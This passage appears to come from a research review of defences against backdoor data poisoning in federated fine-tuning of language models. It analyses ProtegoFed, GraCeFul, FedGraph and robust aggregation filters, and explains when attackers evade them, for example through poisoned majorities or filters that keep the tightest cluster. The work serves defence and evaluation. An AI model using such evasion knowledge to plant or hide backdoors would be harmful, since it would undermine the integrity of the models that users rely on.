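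Content heterogeneity is a more serious obstacle, because the method needs at least as many different mixtures as ingredients. If every client has its own clean distribution, *K* clients have *K* + 1 ingredients including the poison, and each new client adds another ingredient. Clients that share a field make the problem easier. Two clinics with different poisoning ratios and one law firm have three ingredients (medical data, legal data and poison), and their proportions satisfy the condition in the theorem. But this assumes that poisoned samples look the same in medicine and law. Their gradients also depend on the question and the correct part of the answer, so the assumption holds only approximately.

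The basic theorem also treats each client's distribution as known exactly. For *n* samples in *d* dimensions, the version for real data allows a margin of error on the probability of any ball-shaped region of

$$3\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\log(n+1) - \log(\delta/2)}{n}} ,$$

where δ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small. With 200 samples, two dimensions and δ = 1/200, the margin is 0.99, which is useless for a probability between 0 and 1. Worst-case margins like this are often pessimistic, but 200 gradients with 16,384 numbers each are probably far too few for this method.

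Clients that already knew their ratios would have an easier task. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, proved that two unlabelled datasets with different, known shares of a class allow an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error, while one dataset does not. Their correction divides by the difference between the shares. The same happens when one solves the earlier model for the clean mean, leaving out content shifts:

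$$\mu_0 = \frac{p_B\,\bar f_A - p_A\,\bar f_B}{p_B - p_A} .$$

For ratios of 5% and 45%, this gives $1.125\,\bar f_A - 0.125\,\bar f_B$, with a random error about 1.1 times that of a single average. For 5% and 6%, it gives $6\bar f_A - 5\bar f_B$, with an error 7.8 times that of a single average. Nearly equal ratios are therefore little more useful than equal ones.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to federations in *Federated Learning from Only Unlabeled Data with Class-Conditional-Sharing Clients*. They suggest that hospitals could take the class shares from published disease rates. No such source exists for a dataset's poisoning ratio.

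### Which group is clean

Katz-Samuels and colleagues recover the ingredients only up to a permutation, meaning that the method doesn't determine which is which. In the example, the data fit equally well if clients A and B are 95% and 55% poisoned and the names of the two distributions are swapped. For any mixture,

$$(1-p)\,P_0 + p\,P_1 = p\,P_1 + (1-p)\,P_0 ,$$

and nothing in the sum marks one of the terms as poison. Subtracting averages has the same limitation. It gives a line with poison at one end, but either end could be the poisoned one.

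The method in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) needs only one extra piece of information, which of two datasets has the larger share of a class. It provisionally labels every sample in that dataset positive and every sample in the other negative, trains a classifier briefly, and uses the samples whose labels look most reliable to estimate the actual shares.

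A server might similarly know that one client downloaded an unchecked dataset while another wrote its own examples. If the first does have the higher poisoning ratio, the difference between their averages points towards the poison. Wu, Xia and colleagues' method also assumes that each class looks the same in every dataset, so differences in content could still mislead the server.

Assumptions about what poison looks like are riskier. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. They could also make a model trained on unaltered data classify other pictures as tennis balls by adding a small tennis ball to them. They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger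 can't be distinguished from a natural feature.

Something similar can easily happen in text. Suppose every answer about refunds in a shop's customer service data ends with the same link to a returns form. The gradients of these samples would probably form a compact group, much like those of the poisoned answers in the main ProtegoFed tests, which also end with a link. Someone would have to know that the link belongs to the shop to see that the group is harmless.

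Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. This assumption is sensible because an attack that relies on a weak feature won't work well. But the shop's link could also be a strong feature. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of compute. They trained 100,000 small image models to do it for one backdoor, although their detection algorithm uses an approximation that takes less compute.

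For many clients, the simplest solution may be to read a few samples from each group. Random samples from the whole dataset can easily miss a small amount of poison, but if clustering has put the poison in its own group, five samples from each group should be enough to notice a suspicious link. The data can stay with the client. Reading would not catch poisoned samples with correct answers, like the James Bond reviews of Wan and colleagues.

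### How small clients can outvote large ones

In their threat model for ProtegoFed, Zhao and colleagues assume that most data in the federation are clean. This isn't sufficient, because the server counts clients rather than samples. Take a federation of eight clients:

| | Three large clients | Five small clients |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at each client | 10,000 | 200 |
| Local poisoning ratio | 2% | 60% |
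| Poisoned samples in total | 600 | 600 |
| Centroids sent to the server | 3 clean | 5 poisoned |

Poisoned centroids outnumber clean ones five to three, although only 3.9% of all samples are poisoned. If every client separates its samples perfectly, the local search alone finds the 600 poisoned samples at the large clients, for a recall of 50%. After the correction, all eight clients keep their poisoned group and delete the rest, so the federation trains only on the 1,200 poisoned samples.

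The server could instead weight each centroid by the number of samples in its main cluster. The clean side would then win by 29,400 to 600. But this would let one large client decide for everyone. If nine clean clients have 2,000 samples each and a tenth has 40,000, of which 60% are poisoned, the poisoned side wins by 24,000 to 18,000. Counting clients would give the right answer by nine to one. To be safe, the server could calculate both results and request a manual check if they disagree.

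The vote also explains why the correction still raised recall from 11% to 99% in the earlier test, where Zhao and colleagues gave 60% of the clients mostly poisoned data. Half of those clients had one trigger and target output and half had another, so the clean 40% outnumbered each poisoned group.

With one shared backdoor, the result should be the opposite, because the poisoned centroids would form a single group of 60% and the global centroid would lie among the poisoned samples. Every client would then keep its poisoned samples, and recall would fall from 11% to about zero. Yet if the clients are equal in size, 46% of all samples are poisoned in either case. Zhao and colleagues didn't report testing this version, but they found that the method fails when poisoned samples dominate at every client.

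The target output probably matters more here than the trigger, because most of a poisoned sample's gradient comes from the answer tokens. Two attackers who use different triggers but add the same malicious sentence might therefore count as one group.

Even attackers with different outputs could end up in the same group. Hierarchical clustering always stops at two groups, so it would have to merge two of the three groups in this test. If the two kinds of poisoned centroids were closer to each other than to the clean ones, they would merge into a 60% majority. HDBSCAN can keep all three groups apart, but the server uses it only if it has the higher silhouette score. The high recall suggests that the two attackers were not grouped together in this test, though other pairs might be.

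Two unrelated attackers of equal size are a favourable case for the defender. Many honest clients are more likely to acquire a lot of poison by all downloading the same contaminated dataset, in which case they would share one backdoor.

### What theory guarantees about untrusted sources

ProtegoFed succeeded with 60% of clients mostly poisoned, despite a known limit, because the two attackers did not act together. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied how to learn a distribution from many batches of data when an adversary controls some of them. They note that this is impossible once half of the batches are bad, because the adversary can draw its batches from a false distribution and nobody can tell which of the two distributions is real.

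Qiao and Valiant mention two ways around the limit. Someone can supply a small amount of verified data, or the algorithm can return several candidate answers. If a share ε of the batches is bad, there would be perhaps 1/(1 − ε) candidates, which means two or three for ε = 60%. In a federation, the server could send every client the centroid of each large group and let staff read the samples nearest to each centroid.

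When fewer than half of the batches are bad, the limit on accuracy depends on how similar the good ones are. Suppose each batch has *k* samples and the good batches come from distributions within a distance η of the true one, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences in probability. No algorithm can then guarantee an error below

$$2\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2k}} ,$$

even with infinitely many batches. With 200 samples per batch and 10% bad batches, the second term is only 0.005. If the good batches differ by η = 0.1, the first term is 0.2, or 40 times as large, and collecting more samples from each client would not reduce it.

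If 2% of a client's data is poisoned, the data is at most 0.04 from the client's clean distribution on this scale, so it can count as a good batch. The poison is then treated as ordinary variation under the theory, even though poisoning 2% of the data at every client was enough to create a working backdoor in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*.

The algorithm that comes close to this limit would be impractical for gradients. It assumes a finite list of possible values, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the list. The proof also requires fewer than one bad batch in 900, a bound that Qiao and Valiant say can be relaxed only slightly. One bad client in a federation of ten is far above that bound.

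Theory also supports keeping the clients' data separate. If an adversary can corrupt a fixed share of a single dataset, no algorithm can guarantee coming arbitrarily close to the best possible model, however much data there is. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that this guarantee is possible if the data come from several sources, fewer than half of them are corrupted, and the others all follow one distribution. Its algorithm keeps each source that is similar to at least half of the others. Merging the sources first loses the guarantee. Adding sources is not enough to reduce the error to zero, because each source also has to supply more samples.

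This result holds only if most clients have no poisoned data. If 6% of the data is poisoned at all ten clients, there is no clean source to compare with, and the federation is no better off than a single corrupted dataset. The result also assumes that clients' clean data is similar, so a law firm among hospitals might fail the similarity test even if its data is clean. The guarantee covers error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor hardly affects, so a backdoored model could still satisfy it.

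With trusted data, the number of corrupted sources no longer has to be limited. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small reference dataset and give it less weight in training if the two differ. They measure the difference by the discrepancy

$$d_k = \sup_h \big|\hat\epsilon_k(h) - \hat\epsilon_T(h)\big| ,$$

where $\hat\epsilon_k(h)$ is the average loss of model *h* on source *k* and $\hat\epsilon_T(h)$ its average loss on the reference data. The supremum means that one looks for the model on which the two losses differ most. For a language model, this search can only be approximate. The sources don't have to reveal their data, because each can calculate its own discrepancy if it receives the reference set.

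This measure is not well suited to finding backdoors. If a client's data match the reference set except for a poisoned share $p_k$, and no sample can have a loss above $M$, the discrepancy is at most $p_k M$, or 2% of the maximum loss when 2% of the data is poisoned. A clean client from another field could easily have a larger discrepancy. With medical reference data, an honest law firm could therefore lose more weight than a hospital with enough poisoned samples to create a backdoor. The weight also applies to the whole client, so the hospital would not know which samples to remove.

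## Testing detection when poisoning is uneven

ProtegoFed found over 96% of the poisoned samples in every published test where the poisoning ratio varied between clients. GraCeFul, which each client ran on its own data, found between 34% and 97%. But on one dataset, almost half of the samples ProtegoFed discarded were clean. The tests varied only the poison, not the subject matter of the clean data, so they are a poor guide to how the method would work in a federation of hospitals and law firms.

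### Four ways of spreading the poison

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues divided each of four question sets among 25 clients. They compared an even arrangement with three uneven ones.

| Setting | Local poisoning ratios |
|---|---|
| Even (IID) | 10% at every client |
| NIID-1 | Drawn at random between 0 and 40% for each client |
| NIID-2 | Drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, none above 50% |
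| NIID-3 | The same, without the upper limit |

The NIID tests vary only the poisoning ratio across clients. The paper describes no split of the clean data by topic, task or style, although the name "NIID" suggests that these data also differ. Zhao and colleagues justify NIID-1 by pointing out that clients may use different data sources, but they simulate no other effect of those differences.

The experiments in *FedGraph* have nearly the opposite design. Clients had different mixes of short and long texts, while each malicious client normally poisoned half of its data. Neither study varied the data mix and the poisoning ratio independently.

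### Results with even poisoning

When 10% of each client's samples were poisoned, ProtegoFed found all the poisoned samples in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Its lowest recall was 92%, on WebQA with a trigger that puts words in two different parts of the input. The attack success rate was zero in all 16 combinations.

GraCeFul's average recall over the four triggers was 100% on FreebaseQA, 90% on NQ, 84% on CoQA and 74% on WebQA. Testing it only on FreebaseQA would have suggested that it works perfectly on small clients. Such narrow testing is common in the field. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on federated defences and found that around 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even an undefended model is hard to poison.

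Attack success can also differ widely when recall is similar. With the biblical-style trigger, GraCeFul found 84% of the poisoned samples on CoQA and 82% on NQ. It also discarded some clean samples, leaving about 2% of the remaining data poisoned in both cases. The attack then succeeded 94% of the time on CoQA but only 10% on NQ. Backdoors began to work at roughly 2% poisoning in the earlier experiments, so small differences between datasets or training runs may determine whether the attack succeeds. A test should therefore measure the attack success rate as well as recall.

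The paper's text and tables disagree in a few places. For the 92% result on WebQA, the text gives a recall of 99.08% and an F1 of 79.12%, while the table gives 92.00% and 82.71%. The text also gives 97.04% as the worst recall under NIID-2, but a table of further NIID-2 results includes a recall of 96.38%. Two tables also give different F1 scores, 97.85% and 100%, for what appears to be the same run on FreebaseQA. This section uses the figures from the tables, and for that run it uses the main results table.

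### From even poisoning to NIID-1

The effect of NIID-1 on GraCeFul depended heavily on the trigger. On WebQA, its recall rose from 67.69% to 86.59% when the trigger was a rare token, but fell from 82.77% to 51.08% when it was a sentence. ProtegoFed's recall stayed above 98% for all triggers. The averages over the four datasets show much the same pattern.

| Trigger | GraCeFul, even | GraCeFul, NIID-1 | ProtegoFed, even | ProtegoFed, NIID-1 |
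|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 88% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Sentence | 92% | 52% | 100% | 99% |
| Words in two places | 82% | 54% | 98% | 99% |
| Biblical style | 86% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

This table does not isolate the effect of unevenness, because NIID-1 also has more poison than the even setting. Its poisoning ratios are drawn uniformly between 0 and 40%, so they average 20%, twice the ratio in the even setting, and about three clients in four will have more than 10%. On WebQA, a client has about 136 samples, of which 14 are poisoned at a ratio of 10% and 27 at 20%. A larger group of poisoned samples is usually easier to cluster, so the rare-token result may have improved because there was more poison, despite the unevenness.

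Separating the two effects would require a run with 20% poison at every client. Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed at different poisoning ratios while poisoning every client equally, and recall stayed high as long as most of the data was clean. They don't report the same experiment for GraCeFul.

I don't have a good explanation for the sharp drop with the sentence trigger. All four attacks added the same malicious sentence to the answer, so I would expect their gradients to be similar. If Zhao and colleagues drew one set of poisoning ratios for each trigger and reused it for all four datasets, an unlucky draw could have affected a whole row of the table.

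The scores are also odd. GraCeFul's F1 for the sentence trigger on WebQA was 10.46%, which together with a recall of 51.08% implies a precision of about 6%. If 20% of all samples were poisoned, a search that found half of them and flagged every clean sample would have a precision of 11% and an F1 of about 18%. That is the lowest F1 possible at that recall, yet the published score is lower. Either this run had much less poison than expected, or the scores are averages over clients, to which the limit doesn't apply. In both cases, the comparison with the even setting is less reliable than scores given to two decimal places make it appear.

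GraCeFul's recall can vary widely even on pooled data. In their paper on intra-class distance, Chen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 samples from each of two translation datasets, with nominal poisoning ratios of 5% or less. When the trigger was a pair of interjections, such as "well" and "oh", recall was 34% on one dataset and 100% on the other. They also warn that clustering becomes unstable when only about 1% of the data is poisoned, and some clients in NIID-1 will have a ratio that low by chance.

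### Results by α

For the Dirichlet settings, Zhao and colleagues also varied α on FreebaseQA. A lower α means more uneven poisoning. The table gives recall.

| Method and setting | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraCeFul, NIID-2 | 38.2% | 47.8% | 52.4% | 71.9% |
| GraCeFul, NIID-3 | 52.6% | 55.3% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| ProtegoFed, NIID-2 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
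| ProtegoFed, NIID-3 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

GraCeFul generally did better as the poisoning became more even. ProtegoFed's results hardly changed and were lowest at α = 0.3 rather than 0.1, so the small differences are probably due to chance.

How uneven these settings are depends on how the draw works, which the paper doesn't fully explain. If it divides a fixed amount of poison among *K* clients, the poison is about as concentrated as if

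$$\frac{K\alpha + 1}{\alpha + 1}$$

clients shared it equally. With 25 clients, that is about 3 clients at α = 0.1 and 13 at α = 1.

The 50% upper limit in NIID-2 can be a problem for GraCeFul, which always deletes the smaller of two clusters. If the limit cuts higher ratios down to 50%, several clients will have equally large clean and poisoned groups, and GraCeFul's choice of which to delete will be nearly random. Without the limit, as in NIID-3, detection should get worse, because GraCeFul will reliably delete the clean group from a client with 70% poison. Yet for three of the four values of α, GraCeFul's recall was higher under NIID-3. This suggests that the two settings differed in something besides the limit, perhaps in the total amount of poison or in which ratios were drawn. The paper doesn't report the overall poisoned share for either setting.

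A single draw for 25 clients can easily be unusual, especially at α = 0.1, where two or three clients may hold most of the poisoned samples. Repeating each test with several draws would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

### The cost in clean data

Unevenness did lower ProtegoFed's precision. From the even setting to NIID-1, its average recall stayed at 99%, but its average F1 fell from 97% to 92%. NIID-1 had twice as much poison, which should have raised precision. If a method catches all the poison but also flags 1% of the clean samples, its precision is 92% when 10% of the data is poisoned and 96% when 20% is. ProtegoFed must therefore have flagged a larger share of the clean data in NIID-1.

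The paper reports recall *R* and F1 but not precision *P*. Solving the definition of F1 for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} .$$

On NQ under NIID-2, recall was 98.82% and F1 was 71.28%, so

$$P = \frac{0.7128 \times 0.9882}{2 \times 0.9882 - 0.7128} = \frac{0.7044}{1.2636} = 0.557 .$$

About 44% of the samples that ProtegoFed discarded were clean. This calculation is exact if both scores come from a single count over all clients, but approximate if they are averages over clients or triggers. The next table shows the corresponding percentages for the other datasets.

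| Dataset | Recall, NIID-2 | F1, NIID-2 | Precision, NIID-2 | Precision, NIID-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100.00% | 91.35% | 84% | 86% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.53% | 91.90% | 85% | 79% |
| CoQA | 99.76% | 83.00% | 71% | 69% |
| NQ | 98.82% | 71.28% | 56% | 52% |

ProtegoFed's precision on NQ was 56%, so it discarded about 79 clean samples for every 100 poisoned ones it found. The share of clean data that the clients lost also depends on how much of the data was poisoned, so it can't be read from precision alone. If 10% of the 5,000 training samples were poisoned, the clients lost about 390 of their 4,500 clean samples, or 9%. At 20% poison they lost about 780 of 4,000, or 20%, and at 30% they lost about a third.

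Zhao and colleagues also ran ProtegoFed on unpoisoned data, and this test is the best evidence that it does little harm when no samples are poisoned.

| Dataset | Accuracy without ProtegoFed | Accuracy with ProtegoFed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 45.86% | 45.28% | 0.58 |
| FreebaseQA | 64.95% | 64.05% | 0.90 |
| CoQA | 73.09% | 72.29% | 0.80 |
| NQ | 74.80% | 73.95% | 0.85 |

The losses are small, though all four point the same way. On NQ, with 2,000 test questions, the difference is 17 answers.

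These results don't show how much harm the false alarms on NQ do under NIID-2. In the clean test, many clients may have kept all their samples because their silhouette scores were so low. In an uneven federation, every client also reclusters its data around the global centroid, so a client with almost no poison may delete a group of clean samples.

Discarding clean data can lower accuracy by far more than one point. In the pooled tests by Wu and colleagues, CUBE found every sample poisoned with rare tokens, but its precision was only 33% on WebQA and 24% on FreebaseQA. These figures imply that it discarded about 22% of the clean samples in WebQA and about 35% in FreebaseQA. Compared with using no defence, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on WebQA but only 3 points on FreebaseQA. WebQA is smaller and its questions are harder, so each example may matter more. A clustering method also tends to remove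 clean samples that resemble each other, which may leave the model with no examples of that kind of question to learn from.

### Varying content and poison separately

A better test would keep the total amount of poison the same and change one thing at a time. Take 25 clients with 200 samples each and 500 poisoned samples in all. In the even arrangement, every client has 20 of them. In the uneven one, five clients have 80 each, another five have 20 each, and the remaining 15 have none. The researcher then runs both arrangements with similar and with different clean data, which makes four runs:

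| | Similar clean data | Different clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Even poisoning | Baseline | Effect of content alone |
| Uneven poisoning | Effect of unevenness alone | Both together |

The bottom right run is the most important, but interpreting it requires comparing it with the other three. Suppose F1 is 97% at baseline, 92% with uneven poisoning and 90% with different content. If the two effects added up, F1 would be 85% with both. A result of 60% would mean that each effect makes the other much worse, as one would expect if the server confuses unusual content with poison. The published ProtegoFed tests correspond to the left column, except that the amount of poison also changed.

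A fifth run with 20% poison at every client would measure the effect of the amount of poison. All methods and triggers should also use the same sets of poisoning ratios, with several random draws of each. Otherwise, a difference in results between two triggers may be due only to the draws.

Some of the clean clients should have rare content, because they are the most likely to have clean samples flagged as poisoned. For example, a client might have 180 questions in Telugu and 20 in English, none of them poisoned, in a federation where most of the data is English. The two languages form separate clusters, and the global centroid, which is an average of mostly English data, probably falls in the English one. The client would then keep the 20 English samples and delete the 180 clean Telugu ones.

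*FLARE* (2024), which cleans pooled datasets and also uses HDBSCAN, reports the related problem that small but stable clusters of clean samples can seriously interfere with detection. A test with similar clients will contain few such clusters.

The researcher should also run a test with poisoned samples at the clients with rare content. A method that treats everything unusual as poison would do well on that test and badly on the one with the clean Telugu client, so running only one of the tests could be misleading.

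### Using data that people really produced

Splitting a dataset by topic gives the researcher control but leaves out many of the ways real clients differ. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, recommends keeping natural boundaries, such as those between users or hospitals, whenever possible. A small clinic may differ from a large hospital in several ways at once, with fewer records, a different mix of patients and its own way of writing notes.

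*FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) contains four datasets divided by real user. Three are for instruction tuning. The last column below shows how many poisoned samples an average client would have at a 10% poisoning ratio.

| Dataset | Clients | Samples | Average per client | Poisoned at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Aya, in eight languages | 38 | 25,513 | 671 | 67 |
| Fed-WildChat, conversations with ChatGPT | 100 | 52,703 | 527 | 53 |
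| Fed-ChatbotIT, single questions to chatbots | 237 | 6,166 | 26 | 3 |

Fed-Aya seems the best choice for this test. Its clients are people who wrote instructions and answers in their own languages. Six of these languages are well represented in training data, but Arabic and Telugu are not. The number of samples per client also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 815. Detecting poisoned samples in Fed-ChatbotIT would be nearly impossible for a clustering method, because an average client would have only three of them.

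Fed-Aya's answers are also much longer than those in the ProtegoFed tests. They average 225 tokens, so the same malicious sentence would make up about 5% of a poisoned answer, compared with roughly 70% in the ProtegoFed tests. Since gradient methods rely largely on the tokens that poisoned answers share, the extra length alone could make the poison much harder to find. I would want to see the result of this test before trusting either method with a hospital's letters.

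Another weakness of public datasets is that the model may already have been trained on them. *POPri* (2025) raises this concern about older federated datasets and notes that *FedLLM-Bench* doesn't explicitly avoid the problem. POPri's own collection, LargeFedBench, contains speeches by legislators and abstracts from bioRxiv, a server for biology papers. Its experiments use only text published after March 2023, when the training data for its model, LLaMA-3-8B, ends. Newer models have been trained on later text, so tests of them would need more recent material.

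Such contamination could make detection look too easy. A model that has memorised a clean answer gives that answer's tokens high probabilities, so the sample's gradient is small, while a sentence added by the attacker still produces a large gradient. A client's private data would not have this artificial contrast.

These clients are individual users and not organisations. *GuidaPA* (2026), which trains a chatbot for Italian public administration, is closer to the intended use, with two clients that hold different administrative documents. Two clients are too few for the server to find a majority among their centroids, but the paper does measure how much their vocabularies differ. One of its measures is the Hellinger distance,

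$$H(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} ,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of word or phrase *i* at the two clients. It is 0 for identical vocabularies and 1 for vocabularies with nothing in common. If half of one client's words are "patient" and half "form", and the other's are half "form" and half "court", the distance is 0.71. Publishing such a number would help readers judge whether their own clients are more or less alike than those in the test. It should describe the clean data, before the researcher adds any poison.

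### Reporting the worst client

The average result can be good even when the search fails completely for one client. Take the 25 clients with 200 samples each again, and suppose a search finds all 500 poisoned samples but also discards 180 of the 4,500 clean ones. In the first case below, every client loses 4% of its clean data. In the second, the clean client with 180 Telugu questions loses all of them, and the other clients lose nothing.

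| | Small losses everywhere | One client loses its Telugu data |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 74% | 74% |
| Clean data kept, all clients together | 96% | 96% |
| Clean data kept, average client | 96% | 96% |
| Clean data kept, harmonic mean | 96% | 74% |
| Clean data kept, tenth percentile | 96% | 100% |
| Clean data kept, worst client | 96% | 10% |

The usual measures are the same whether the losses are spread across clients or fall on one. F1 is 85% in both cases, close to ProtegoFed's 83% on CoQA under NIID-2.

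Research on the fairness of federated models already uses suitable measures. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), a study of fine-tuning for healthcare, reports the mean, the minimum and the harmonic mean of the clients' accuracies. If $a_k$ is the result at client *k*, the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/a_k} ,$$

which drops sharply if even one client does badly. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) adds the tenth percentile, because the minimum over ten clients can vary a lot by chance. In the Telugu example, however, the tenth percentile is a perfect 100%, since only one client in 25 is affected. It can supplement the minimum but not replace it.

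The finished model also needs testing separately for each client. An overall loss of 0.8 accuracy points could mean that the model became slightly worse at everything, or that its accuracy fell by 40 points on a topic that makes up 2% of the test questions. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) recommends that all federated language research with pretrained models report the worst client's accuracy next to the average. In its experiments, the pretrained model DistilBERT did worse for the worst client than a simple network trained from scratch when clients differed extremely, although pretraining helped when they differed moderately.

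A client's own test questions may be too narrow for this purpose. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* notes that if a client's data all belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class would look perfect on them. The paper's main measure therefore covers the client's classes but uses test examples from the whole federation. Similarly, a model that answered every question in Telugu could look good to the Telugu client unless someone also tested it in English.

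Recall should also be reported separately for each client that has poison. At α = 0.3 under NIID-2, ProtegoFed missed 3.6% of the poisoned samples. If there were 500 poisoned samples, it missed 18, and all 18 could have been at one client with 200 samples, leaving 9% of that client's data poisoned. The shared model would probably be safe, because one affected client in ten had almost no effect in the earlier experiments. But if that client later fine-tuned its own copy of the model on the same data, other clients' data would not dilute the poison.

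## Filtering whole client updates

A server can also look for poison in the updates it receives, without asking clients to search their data. It drops suspicious-looking updates or gives them less weight in the average. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*, two such filters kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed when most did. Filters are less reliable when clients' clean data differ, because an honest client with unusual data can look more suspicious than an attacker.

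### What a weight can remove

Suppose the server gives client *k* a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1, on top of its share of the data. The combined update is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_k w_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k w_k n_k} .$$

The weight applies to everything the client has learned, whether from clean or poisoned samples. The server receives a single update from each client and can't tell which part of it came from which sample. The poisoned share of the data behind the combined update is

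$$p(w) = \frac{\sum_k w_k n_k p_k}{\sum_k w_k n_k} .$$

This is a weighted average of the local poisoning ratios, so no choice of weights can bring it below the lowest local ratio.

The table uses the earlier federation of ten equal clients, in which 600 of 10,000 samples are poisoned. It shows the best result a server could achieve if it knew every client's poisoning ratio.

| Where the poison is | Clients to drop | Poisoned share afterwards | Clean data lost |
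|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at one client | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| 15% at each of four clients | 4 | 0% | 36% |
| 6% at all ten clients | None worth dropping | 6% | 0% |

Dropping one heavily poisoned client clearly makes sense, but dropping four lightly poisoned ones removes over a third of the clean data. The loss is greater than that fraction suggests if one of the four is the only hospital in the federation.

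### Updates that deviate from the rest

Most filters rely on harmful updates lying far from the others. Krum, one of the best known, needs an estimate, *f*, of how many of the *n* clients are malicious. In each round, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates, then uses only the update with the lowest total.

FLAME clusters the updates by direction with HDBSCAN and discards those that deviate too far. It then shrinks unusually large updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains. FreqFed applies the discrete cosine transform to the updates, keeps the low frequencies, clusters the results with HDBSCAN and averages the largest cluster. The order of the numbers in the matrices is largely arbitrary, as with GraCeFul, so it isn't obvious why low frequencies should be more informative.

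Content heterogeneity can defeat this approach. The distances below are invented for an example with ten clients, three of them malicious. Krum adds five distances for each update.

| | Similar clean data | Different clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between two honest updates | 10 | 100 |
| Between two malicious updates | 10 | 10 |
| Between an honest and a malicious update | 60 | 100 |
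| Krum total for an honest update | 50 | 500 |
| Krum total for a malicious update | 200 | 320 |

Krum picks an honest update when the clients' clean data is similar. When it differs, the honest updates are as far from each other as from the malicious ones, while the malicious updates are still close together, so Krum picks a malicious update. Even when Krum picks an honest update, the model learns from only one client in that round, which works poorly when clients have different data, such as a clinic and a law firm.

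In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*, Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL on clients with poisoned data. FoundationFL adds artificial updates to the real ones and combines them with a robust rule such as the median. When fewer than half of the clients were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero. Under FoundationFL, the rate rose with the number of affected clients, as it did with no defence. When most clients were affected, none of the three methods worked.

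The result below one half is better than one might expect when honest clients have picked up the poison by accident. Accuracy under Krum and FreqFed also fell by only 1% to 2% on average. But the study's main experiments used IID data, which makes filtering easier. Clean updates resemble each other, so the affected ones stand out, and the remaining clients have the same kind of data as those the server drops. If each client's data came from a different field, dropping four out of ten clients could remove whole subjects from training.

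### A filter that favours the attackers

Chen and colleagues got very different results for FreqFed in *FedGraph*. Four of the ten clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data, and the mix of short and long texts varied between clients. The table gives averages over five backdoors that made Llama-2-7B-Chat insult the user. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

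| Filter | Malicious updates removed | Honest updates removed | Malicious share of what remains | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40% | 68% |
| FLAME | 19% | 50% | 52% | 74% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% | 51% | 72% |

(The paper gives 15.94% for FLAME's average detection, but that leaves out one of the five backdoors.)

Both filters did worse than removing updates at random. They removed a larger share of the honest updates than of the malicious ones, so attackers became the majority of the remaining clients, and the backdoors worked slightly better than with no filter. One would expect this if the malicious updates formed the tightest group and the filters classified that group as clean.

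Chen and colleagues' attackers had far more poisoned data than those in the other study and also enlarged their updates, so the difference in text length may not explain FreqFed's errors. Testing FreqFed on Chen and colleagues' IID split would help to settle this, but they report only FedGraph and plain averaging there.

### Updates that agree too closely

FedGraph starts from the opposite assumption. Honest clients learn from different data, so their updates point in different directions, whereas attackers who share a backdoor push the model the same way. In each round, the server looks for such patterns in three steps:

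1. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and links two clients if the result is above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles, whatever their size.
2. It describes each client by three numbers that summarise its position in the network of links.
3. It clusters these descriptions with HDBSCAN and gives zero weight to every client outside the main cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients.

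Degree centrality is the number of links a client has. Closeness centrality is high if the client can reach the others in few or short steps. Betweenness centrality measures how often a client lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$C_B(i) = \sum_{s \neq i \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}} ,$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between clients *s* and *t*, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through client *i*. If A has a link to B and B to C, but A has none to C, then B lies on the only path from A to C. B has a betweenness of 1, and the other two have 0.

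Chen and colleagues published the three numbers for two examples, each with four malicious and six honest clients.

| | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, malicious clients | 3 | 0 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Example 1, honest clients | 5 | 0 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Example 2, malicious clients | 3 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Example 2, honest clients | 0 | 0 | 0 |

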